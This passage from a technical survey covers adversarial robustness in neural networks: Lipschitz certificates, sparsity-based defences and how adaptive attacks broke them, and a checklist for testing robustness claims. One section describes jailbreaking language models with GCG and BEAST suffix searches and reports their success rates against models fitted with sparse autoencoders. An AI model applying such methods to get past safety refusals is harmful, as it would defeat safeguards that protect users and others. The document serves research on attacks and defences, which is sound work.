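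The damage in this example is small. An attack can switch on h₃ only from points with x₁ above 0.95, and if the data fill the square evenly, h₃ makes an extra 0.16 percent of them vulnerable. But how much a unit adds to the damage depends on its outgoing weights as well as on how many data points lie near its boundary. Training on clean data doesn't change a dead unit's outgoing weights, except through any weight decay, so they can stay large.

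### Bounds that leave out inactive units

Units that no permitted attack can switch on cannot help the attacker, so a bound on the network's sensitivity can exclude their weights. The usual bound includes them because it multiplies the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs.

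Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, derive a tighter bound for each input. They measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, which is called an l₂ budget. In their definition, the hidden layers are sparse local Lipschitz at x if there is a set I of inactive units, a radius r and a scale l such that, for every δ no longer than r,

- every unit in I stays off, and
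- the output of the last hidden layer changes by at most l‖δ‖₂.

For a single hidden layer, r is the distance from x to the nearest point where a unit in I would switch on, which is the smallest value of |wᵢ·x + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖₂ among those units. The scale l is the spectral norm of the weight matrix without the rows in I. For an l∞ budget, ‖wᵢ‖₁ replaces ‖wᵢ‖₂, which recovers the condition for a dead unit. With several layers, the scales multiply, and the distance in each layer is divided by the most that the layers below can magnify a perturbation.

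Their main theorem turns this into a certificate. Let A be the matrix of output weights, and let the margin be the lead of the highest class score over the second highest. The predicted class cannot change for any perturbation of length up to

min(r, margin / (2‖A‖l))

where ‖A‖ is the spectral norm of A. The factor of 2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the winning score and raises its rival.

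Adding units to I lowers l, but it may also lower r, because some of those units may be closer to switching on. A single unit in I just below its threshold would make r almost zero. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid this by leaving borderline units out of I and treating them as possibly active. Within the radius, the network is then equivalent to a smaller ReLU network without the units in I, and the remaining units can switch on or off.

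The four-unit network shows how much the choice can matter. It has one output, so the margin is |f| and the factor of 2 drops out. Since the units in I output zero everywhere within the radius, we can also ignore their output weights. Both points in the table have a margin of 0.4.

| Units in I | Bound on output change per unit of input change | Certified radius at (0.8, 0.2) | Certified radius at (1, −0.2) |
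|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| h₄ | 17.5 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| h₃ and h₄ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

At (0.8, 0.2), leaving out both units makes the certified radius 14 times as large. The new radius is 0.2, which is exactly the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. At (1, −0.2), the certified radius is limited to 0.05 because h₃ would switch on at that distance, while the true distance to a change of class is about 0.088.

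Real networks gain less. Muthukumar and Sulam trained fully connected networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and on SVHN, and report that their bound was typically two to three times smaller than the global Lipschitz bound. They also compared their certificates with those of FastLip and RecurJac on networks with two hidden layers of 500 units. Their sparse method was much faster, but RecurJac certified the most images on ordinarily trained networks. When training also pushed the weight vectors in each layer towards being orthogonal, the sparse method did best on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN.

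These results concern what someone can prove about a given network. Leaving inactive units out of the calculation shows that the standard bound was too pessimistic, but it does not make the network more robust. To do that, training would have to move the inactive units further from their thresholds or lower the sensitivity of the remaining units relative to the margin.

### A guarantee for sparse codes

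An earlier paper, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, applies the same idea to a model that is sparse by design. It represents an input x as a combination of a few columns, or atoms, of a matrix D called a dictionary. The code z, which gives the weight of each atom, minimizes

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

A larger λ sets more entries of z to zero. A linear classifier then predicts the class from z.

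The theorem depends on how close the unused atoms are to entering the code. For each atom Dᵢ, let

gᵢ = λ − |Dᵢ·(x − Dz)|

The value gᵢ is zero for an atom in use. For an unused atom, it is how much the atom's correlation with the unexplained part of x must grow before the atom can come into use. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)th smallest gᵢ, so all but s atoms have a gᵢ of at least τₛ.

Sulam and colleagues prove that the predicted class cannot change for any perturbation of length up to

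min(τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − ηₛ)/c)

Here ρ is the margin, c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, and ηₛ measures how far groups of s atoms are from being orthogonal. The first term keeps the unused atoms out of the code. The second term keeps the change in the code, at most ‖δ‖₂/√(1 − ηₛ), too small to overcome the margin.

Suppose there are four orthogonal atoms, λ is 0.3, and the atoms' correlations with x are 0.8, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. The code is then (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0), and the values of gᵢ are 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.25. With s = 2, the certified radius is at most 0.025, because the third atom is close to becoming active. With s = 3, the third atom may become active without breaking the proof, so the limit rises to 0.125. Leaving a borderline ReLU unit out of I works the same way.

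Since no gᵢ can exceed λ, the certified radius cannot exceed λ/2. Sulam and colleagues tested models with λ = 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, so the largest possible radii were 0.1 and 0.15, or 10 and 15 percent of the maximum input length of 1 that their theory assumes. On 200 test images, the share both correctly classified and certified was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Raising λ would allow larger radii but leave less information in the code, so the classifier would misclassify more clean images.

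### Why fewer active units may not help

Deleting rows from one matrix can never raise its spectral norm, but switching off a unit can still make the whole function steeper. Consider

f(x) = 5ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x + 1)

For positive x, both units are active and the slope is 5 − 4 = 1. For x between −1 and 0, only the second unit is active and the slope is −4. The function is four times as steep with half as many active units because the first unit's slope no longer offsets the second's.

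The weights of the active units can also grow. Larger weights keep gradients steady in a sparse layer, and they also restore the gradient with respect to the input, so a network that can train despite high sparsity may be about as sensitive to perturbed inputs as a dense one.

Sensitivity also has to be compared with the margin. Multiplying all of a network's output weights by 10 makes its Lipschitz constant 10 times as large but changes no prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores is not informative by itself. For example, a sparser network is no more robust than a denser one if it has half the slope but also half the margin.

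Finally, neither guarantee covers perturbations that might switch on too many inactive units. In the four-unit network, the gradient changes from (0, 2) to (10, 2) when h₃ becomes active, which makes it about five times as long. High sparsity at clean inputs therefore gives little protection if many units are just below their thresholds.

### The law of robustness

A network may also need many parameters to fit its data smoothly, and dead units reduce the number in use. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions closely enough must have a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

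√(nd/p)

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely it fits the noise. A network with about n parameters may be able to fit the data, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians. It means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For random labels of −1 and 1, the argument runs as follows, up to constants:

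1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot be near −1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near 1 on another. One of the two sets has probability at most e^(−d/L²).
2. The function therefore fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N × e^(−nd/L²).
4. A network with p parameters can represent about eᵖ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

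The law applies only when the labels contain noise and the network fits some of it, so stopping training early can avoid the law. The general version also assumes that the weights are not enormous. A small network compressed from a large one is still subject to the law because it has few parameters.

Dead units reduce p, the number of parameters in use, but activation sparsity alone need not, because different inputs can use different units. If 30 percent of the units in every layer were dead, p would fall to roughly 49 percent of its full value, and the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant would rise by a factor of 1/√0.49, or about 1.4. The actual constant would not necessarily rise, because it may already be far above the bound.

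For networks with one hidden layer, Shmalo (2026) proves in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/(k + 1)), up to a logarithmic factor, however large the weights are. Here k is the number of distinct boundaries inside the input domain where the function's slope changes. A unit that is always off or always on throughout the domain adds no such boundary. But the domain is a whole sphere or ball, not just the training points, so a unit that is dead only on the training set may still add one.

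It is less certain whether the law explains how real networks behave. Bubeck and Sellke compare it with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law suggests that robustness requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because the effective dimension is a guess and the experiments used l∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns Euclidean distance.

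Later papers extend the law to new settings, but they don't show that size alone makes a network robust. Von Berg and colleagues prove a version for classifiers, which need about nd parameters to keep the average distance to the decision boundary large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the original law to data with heavier tails. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the output weights on top of fixed random units. These models are non-robust at any size by Bombari and colleagues' measure of sensitivity. Keeping more units alive may therefore make a smooth fit possible without ensuring that training produces one.

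### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer has many parameters but uses few of them on any one input. It contains E sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only one or two of them, so all the units in the other experts are inactive. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the extra parameters make such models more robust, as the law of robustness would allow.

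Their analysis uses a smooth version of the layer, f(x) = p₁(x)f₁(x) + … + p_E(x)f_E(x), where fᵢ is an expert and pᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The router computes these weights by applying a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1, to the scores sᵢ·x. Puigcerver and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant by the sum of two terms. One is the largest Lipschitz constant of any expert. The other measures how much the output can change because the router's weights change. With two experts weighted equally, this second term is

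¼ × |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × ‖s₁ − s₂‖₂

The term is close to zero when the router gives one expert nearly all the weight. When the router splits the weight more evenly, the term grows with the difference between the experts' outputs.

For the experts themselves, they compare one linear model, fitted to all the data by least squares, with E linear models fitted to separate groups of data. Suppose the groups lie in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so that each group varies in directions the others do not use. The weight vector w of the single model then satisfies

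‖w‖₂² ≥ ‖w₁‖₂² + … + ‖w_E‖₂²

The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its weight vector. If the experts' weight vectors are equally long, each expert's constant is at most 1/√E of the single model's, or at most half with four experts. An attacker can exploit only the weights used for the input's group.

The advantage shrinks when the groups overlap, and it can reverse. If the second group contains the negatives of the inputs in the first, with the same targets, the best single model has w = 0, while the experts usually have non-zero weights. The single model is then completely insensitive to perturbations, but only because it gives the same output for every input. The theorem also assumes fixed routing, so it does not cover attacks that send an input to a different expert.

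Puigcerver and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on image-classifying transformers. The mixture-of-experts model replaced every second MLP layer with 32 experts and used two of them for each image patch. On ImageNet, its error on clean images was 17.8 percent, against 19.3 percent for the ordinary model, and its error stayed lower over a wide range of attack budgets. After adversarial training, which trains models on perturbed images, the clean error was 49.8 percent for the mixture model and 51.7 percent for the ordinary one, and the mixture model again had lower error under attack for most budgets.

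This advantage is hard to attribute to robustness alone, since the mixture model was also more accurate on clean images. It needed 12.4 billion operations per image, about 39 percent more than the ordinary model's 8.9 billion, although the paper describes the two as using the same amount of computation. An enlarged ordinary model roughly matched the mixture model but needed 17.9 billion. On JFT-300M, the much larger dataset used for initial training, adding experts improved robustness up to 16 experts. On ImageNet, all the models with more than two experts performed about equally well under attack.

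The attacks often changed which experts were active. In the first mixture layer, projected gradient descent changed up to about 20 percent of the selection, and AutoPGD, a stronger version that adjusts its own step size, changed about 50 percent. Accuracy under attack still followed the same trend as in the ordinary model. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts give similar outputs near the boundaries between them, which would keep the second term of their bound small. The damage from a changed activation pattern therefore depends on how much the newly active units change the output.

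Leaving most of a network inactive gives little protection if an attacker can fool the active part, and the active experts may be more vulnerable than the router. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports separate tests of the two in models with four experts. The experts' robust accuracy fell below 4 percent on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and below 30 percent on TinyImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The router was considerably more robust in both cases.

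## Enforced sparsity as a defence against adversarial attacks

Several researchers have tried to make networks more robust to adversarial attacks by forcing most of their units to stay off. The best-known of these defences did well against the attacks their designers chose, but failed against adaptive attacks, which other researchers designed for the specific defence. The usual reason is gradient masking, where attacks fail because they get no useful gradient, but harmful perturbations still exist and can be found by other methods.

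### Saturated networks

*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) added a training penalty that pushes each pre-activation towards the flat part of the activation function. ReLU is flat below zero, so the penalty on a pre-activation z is max(0, z), which is the unit's output. Cetin and colleagues later used the same kind of penalty to make language models sparse.

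Nayebi and Ganguli tested their networks on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, with the direction set by the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, an ordinary fully connected ReLU network classified 0.4 percent of the attacked images correctly. An adversarially trained network classified 91.0 percent correctly, and the saturated network classified 94.6 percent correctly without adversarial training.

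Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and examined their gradients. In a version with sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the gradient was exactly zero at every pixel for 97.9 percent of the images. FGSM shifts each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it left those images unchanged.

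In the ReLU version, they traced the problem to the softmax at the output, which turns class scores into probabilities. If there are two classes and the correct one leads by a score gap g, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to g is −1/(1 + eᵍ). At g = 100 this is about −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and 32-bit arithmetic will typically round the winning probability to exactly 1 and the slope to zero. Dividing both scores by 20 shrinks the gap to 5 and gives a slope of about −0.007, which is easy to compute and leads to the same attack direction.

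Brendel and Bethge scaled down the output layer in this way to compute a perturbation, then applied it to the original network, whose accuracy fell from 98.0 to 8.4 percent. A similar correction reduced the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6 to 1.7 percent. They did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be sure that the original networks had the same flaw. But in their own ReLU network, the sparse hidden layers evidently passed back enough gradient for a one-step attack to succeed.

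### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, proposed switching off a different random set of units each time the network runs. Their method, SAP, needs no retraining. In a layer with activations h₁ to hₙ, unit j gets the probability

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / (|h₁| + … + |hₙ|)

SAP uses these probabilities to draw r units with replacement, and sets the rest to zero. It divides each remaining activation by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, the chance of drawing that unit at least once, which keeps the average activation the same. With activations of 6, 3 and 1 and three draws, the units survive 94, 66 and 27 percent of the time. When the smallest one survives, SAP raises it from 1 to about 3.7.

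An attacker cannot know which units will be on, so they have to average the gradient over many random runs. Dhillon and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 with an iterative attack that averaged the gradient over 10 runs at each step. They also applied perturbations computed on the ordinary network to the network with SAP. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Budget ε | Ordinary network | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, perturbations from the ordinary network |
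|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

The direct attack had full knowledge of the defence but did much less damage than perturbations made for a different network. An attacker with that knowledge could also have used those perturbations, so robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 50.8 percent, not the 76.7 percent measured under the direct attack. Dhillon and colleagues attributed this difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly. By their description, the attack also took only four steps at the largest of these budgets.

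Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked SAP again in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They too averaged the gradient over 10 runs, but they also fixed a numerical fault in the rescaling step, which divides by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9 percent at ε = 0.015, just under 4/255, and to zero at ε = 0.031, about 8/255.

The fault may also explain why other kinds of randomness didn't protect the network as SAP seemed to, a question Dhillon and colleagues left open after trying dropout, random noise and random pruning of weights. SAP divides by a number that depends on the activations, and therefore on the input, so the attack's gradient has to pass through the division. None of the other methods divides by anything that depends on the input.

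### k-winners-take-all

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao et al., 2019) proposed a defence that deliberately disrupts the gradient. In a layer with N units, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, where k is a fixed fraction γ of N, rounded down.

This switching is more abrupt than ReLU's. A ReLU unit that switches on starts from an output of zero, so the network's output changes continuously, though its slope may jump. A k-WTA unit can jump from zero to a large value. Suppose k = 1, two units have values of 5.00 and 4.90, and their output weights are 1 and −0.5. Only the first unit is on, so the output is 5.00. If a tiny perturbation changes the values to 4.94 and 4.96, the second unit takes over and the output drops to −2.48. A linear estimate from the gradient at the original input would have been 4.94. With ReLU, the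 output would have gone from 2.55 to 2.46 and the predicted class would have stayed the same. k-WTA can therefore create adversarial examples that a ReLU network doesn't have.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested the released k-WTA networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.1, the setting with the best reported results. Xiao and colleagues had reported robust accuracy of 13.1 percent for a ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 50.0 percent for one with adversarial training.

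The original attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no random restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. When they plotted the loss near clean images, they saw a series of plateaus with sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1 percent of the input range. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the jumps.

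They therefore estimated the average slope of the loss over a much wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations for each estimate. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0 percent for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained one.

The second figure means k-WTA made adversarial training worse. A ReLU network with the same architecture keeps roughly 48 percent accuracy at this budget after adversarial training, even against strong attacks. With k-WTA, the attack used for training couldn't reliably find harmful perturbations, so the network learned to resist only weak ones.

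Xiao and colleagues had also tried a black-box attack, which does not use the network's gradients. They made perturbations on a separately trained copy of the network and applied them to the defended one. But two networks trained from different starting points can differ greatly internally, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50 percent robust accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests left out a more capable black-box attacker, who has the training data and can query the defended network.

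### Sparse transformers and random corruption

Li and colleagues, who measured the sparsity of T5, also trained Top-k Transformers, which keep only the k largest hidden outputs in each MLP layer. This is the same operation as k-WTA, used for a different purpose. With a small k, the networks were less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data and more accurate on images with added noise. They were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched their accuracy.

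As with Whitaker and Whitley's corrupted images, none of this is evidence of adversarial robustness. Random noise rarely points in the direction that does the most damage. For a linear function with weights w, changing each input by ε with a random sign typically changes the output by about ε‖w‖₂, while an attacker who chooses the signs can change it by ε‖w‖₁. If a linear CIFAR-10 classifier gave all 3,072 pixel values weights of equal size, the attack would change the output about 55 times as much as the noise.

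### MeanSparse

A more recent defence adds sparsity to networks that are already robust. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, take an adversarially trained network and insert an extra operation before each activation function. For each channel (a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image), they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values over the training set. The operation replaces a value a as follows:

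- if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, it outputs μ
- otherwise, it outputs a unchanged

With μ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, a value of 2.1 becomes 2, while 2.5 stays the same. This makes the deviations from the mean sparse, so a unit set to μ may still be active. The rationale is that small deviations carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

Amini and colleagues applied this to leading models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes AutoPGD and one that doesn't use gradients. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the first two rows, 4/255 for ImageNet, and a Euclidean length of 128/255 for the last row.

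| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.68 → 93.63 | 73.71 → 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 → 75.17 | 42.67 → 44.78 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 → 78.86 | 59.56 → 62.12 |
| CIFAR-10, l₂ budget | 95.54 → 95.49 | 84.97 → 87.28 |

All four results were records on the leaderboard in 2024. But adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness. When Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, accuracy at a budget of 1/255 rose from 49 to 52 percent with α = 0.2, but at 4/255 it was still almost zero.

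The gains on top of adversarial training are small enough that gradient masking could explain them, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. Its output is constant inside the window around the mean, so the gradient there is zero. They ran two tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to check whether masking explained the gains.

The first was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Accuracy under this attack rose from 57.4 to 60.3 percent with α = 0.2, so MeanSparse seems to have some effect beyond masking gradients. But Square Attack was fairly weak here, since AutoPGD reduced the unmodified network's accuracy to 49.1 percent.

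The second was an adaptive version of projected gradient descent, which avoids perturbations that MeanSparse would block. It left the network with 53.6 percent accuracy, compared with 51.6 percent for the unmodified network. However, AutoPGD, which is not tailored to MeanSparse, had reduced the same defended network to 50.4 percent. The adaptive attack was therefore weaker than the standard one, and its result is little help in judging how much of the gain is real.

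A more direct test would apply each inserted operation when computing the output but treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. Tramèr and colleagues describe this technique for defences that are hard to differentiate, but Amini and colleagues do not list it among their ten follow-up experiments.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks imitate biological neurons more closely than standard networks do. Each unit adds its inputs over several time steps to a running total, the membrane potential, and outputs 1 (a spike) when the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope of this step function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. To train the network, researchers replace this slope with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that is steepest near the threshold.

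An attack on a spiking network needs a surrogate gradient, just as training does. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that using the same surrogate for both can make the network seem more robust than it is. It recommends trying several surrogates on each input until an attack succeeds.

Some recent work credits sparse gradients with making these networks robust, and the idea behind this is sound. If only s entries of a linear function's gradient are non-zero, an attack can be at most √s times as effective as random noise of the same size. It is harder to establish whether the gradient used by the attack accurately predicts how the network responds to a change in its input.

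In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2026) varied gradient sparsity by changing how their networks shrink images between layers. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch and passes a gradient only to that value, whereas average pooling passes a gradient to every value in the patch. On CIFAR-10, switching an 18-layer network from max to average pooling raised clean accuracy from 73.8 to 75.8 percent but lowered accuracy under a 7-step projected gradient descent attack (ε = 8/255) from 34.3 to 25.7 percent.

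Luu and Luu argue that masking was not responsible because the gradients had stable, normal sizes. But a gradient of normal size can still be misleading, as it was for k-WTA. They also used only one-step and seven-step attacks, and they call for stronger attacks on networks with very sparse gradients.

The number of steps matters a great deal in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), penalizes membrane potentials close to the threshold and adds random noise to the units. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

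| Attack | Ordinary training | TGO | Adversarial training | TGO and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| One step | 14.1 | 51.4 | 39.1 | 63.0 |
| 7 steps | 0.0 | 11.7 | 21.2 | 42.5 |
| 20 steps | 0.0 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 24.8 |
| 40 steps | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 20.1 |

On its own, TGO mostly slows the attack down. Combining it with adversarial training still helps at 40 attack steps, but the lead over adversarial training alone has shrunk from 21 points to 7, and accuracy has not yet levelled off. On CIFAR-100 with a different architecture, the combination was slightly worse than adversarial training alone at 40 steps (6.6 versus 7.5 percent accuracy).

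TGO has two effects that are hard to separate. Moving potentials away from the threshold makes it harder for a small perturbation to switch units on or off, which is a real benefit and the same property that gives better sparse local Lipschitz bounds. It also moves potentials away from the region where the surrogate gradient is large, so the attack has smaller gradients to use.

Wang and colleagues also ran stronger attacks on CIFAR-100 that averaged gradients over three noise samples. Against a version that targets several wrong classes, TGO with adversarial training scored 11 points higher than adversarial training alone at 7 steps and 3.5 points higher at 40.

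### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

Attacks on language models are often jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some add a suffix of apparently meaningless tokens to the request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) improves the suffix step by step using the model's gradients, while BEAST searches for one without gradients.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted a trained sparse autoencoder into one middle layer of each of several models, so that later layers received its reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. Across six models, the median success rate of the GCG attack fell from 55 to 19 percent, and that of the BEAST attack fell from 19 to 10 percent.

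They then varied the number of features active at once in Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters. Sparser autoencoders let fewer attacks through:

| Active features | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9 |
| 36 | 3.2 |
| 68 | 14.4 |
| 138 | 15.6 |
| 310 | 21.2 |

Llama 3.1 showed a weaker trend in the same direction, from 0.5 percent with 32 active features to 2.3 percent with 256.

Saiyed and colleagues made all the suffixes in this experiment for the original model, then tried them on the model with the autoencoder. The figures therefore measure how well attacks transfer, and do not show that sparser models have fewer harmful inputs. A sparser autoencoder changes the activations more, so it is not surprising that suffixes tuned to the original activations stop working.

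Saiyed and colleagues did attack the modified models directly, but tested each at only one sparsity level. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent. The last three columns are for models with an autoencoder.

| Model | Original model, direct attack | No suffix | Suffix from the original model | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
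| Gemma 27B | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 8B | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 70B | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

Direct attacks on Gemma 9B succeeded about four times as often as transferred ones, so the very low success rates in the sparsity experiment probably understate the danger considerably.

The two Llama models have the opposite problem, because suffixes designed to break them worked only about half as often as adding no suffix. An attacker could always leave the suffix out, so these results reflect a failure to find good suffixes and do not measure how many exist. BEAST had similar trouble with Gemma 9B, where it never succeeded in a direct attack on the modified model, while GCG succeeded 38 percent of the time.

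Saiyed and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not involved, because gradients can flow through the autoencoder. But they found that the autoencoder made the attack's search harder. With the autoencoder added to Llama 8B, the attack's final loss was 31 percent higher than on the original model, and successive gradients were much more similar to each other, which they interpret as a sign of stagnation. They attribute this to a bottleneck that leaves the attack fewer directions to explore. However, a stagnating search may only need more time or a better method.

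One of their own experiments gives some evidence for this. They ran GCG on the modified Llama 8B for 1,500 steps instead of 500, using 50 requests, and then tried the suffixes on the original model. The success rate on the original model rose from 24 to 64 percent, so the 500-step search had stopped well before finding the best suffixes it could. They do not report how the longer search changed the success rate on the modified model itself.

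Ready-made jailbreak prompts avoid this problem because they involve no search. The benefit against these prompts depended on how Saiyed and colleagues judged the replies. Average attack success fell from 23 to 16 percent according to one automated judge and from 45 to 41 percent according to another, but barely changed when they counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. The autoencoder may offer some real protection, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the sparsity figures make it appear.

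### How to check a claim of robustness

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and broke every one. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. No set of attacks can prove that a network is robust, but several checks can reveal that the attacks were too weak:

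- **Compare direct and transferred attacks.** Someone who knows the defended network can also use any perturbation that works on an undefended one. If transferred perturbations do more damage, the direct attack is not working properly.
- **Keep going until accuracy stops falling.** This means more steps and several random starts. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10 points or more.
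- **Raise the budget until the network fails.** With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy stays above that level, the attack is at fault.
- **Try attacks that don't use gradients.** If they do better than gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading. If they do worse, the result is inconclusive, because these attacks are often weak.
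- **Repair the gradient.** For a random defence, this means averaging over many runs. For one with jumps or flat regions, it means using a smooth substitute when computing the gradient, then testing the perturbation on the real network.
- **Combine the attacks input by input.** The network should get credit for an input only if it withstands every attack. Averaging each attack separately and reporting the lowest figure can hide failures, since different attacks may succeed on different inputs.
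- **Include an adversarially trained network without the defence.** A combined defence can score well above an undefended network and still be less robust than adversarial training alone.

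## Activation functions in adversarial training

Each update in adversarial training uses the gradient with respect to the input to build a perturbed example, and the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the network to that example. Both gradients depend on the slope of the activation function. The slope for negative pre-activations determines whether an inactive unit can learn, and the function's smoothness at zero determines how abruptly the gradients change when a unit switches on or off.

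The table compares five common functions. For negative z, leaky ReLU has a slope of 0.01 here, and the exponential linear unit (ELU) outputs eᶻ − 1.

| Function | Slope at z = −1 | Slope at z = −5 | Jump in slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | from 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 | from 0.01 to 1 |
| ELU | 0.37 | 0.007 | none |
| GELU | −0.08 | −0.000007 | none |
| SiLU | 0.07 | −0.03 | none |

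Only leaky ReLU guarantees every inactive unit a usable gradient, but its slope still jumps at zero by nearly as much as ReLU's. The slopes of the three smooth functions change continuously but approach zero for very negative inputs.

### Smoother gradients

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue that the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero weakens adversarial training. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet using a one-step attack with a maximum perturbation of 4/255, then measured robust accuracy against a 200-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

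In their first experiment, the network always used ReLU to compute its outputs, but for some of the gradients they replaced ReLU's slope with 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), the slope of a smooth function called softplus.

| Gradients that used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Input gradients, for the attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight gradients, for the updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
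| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

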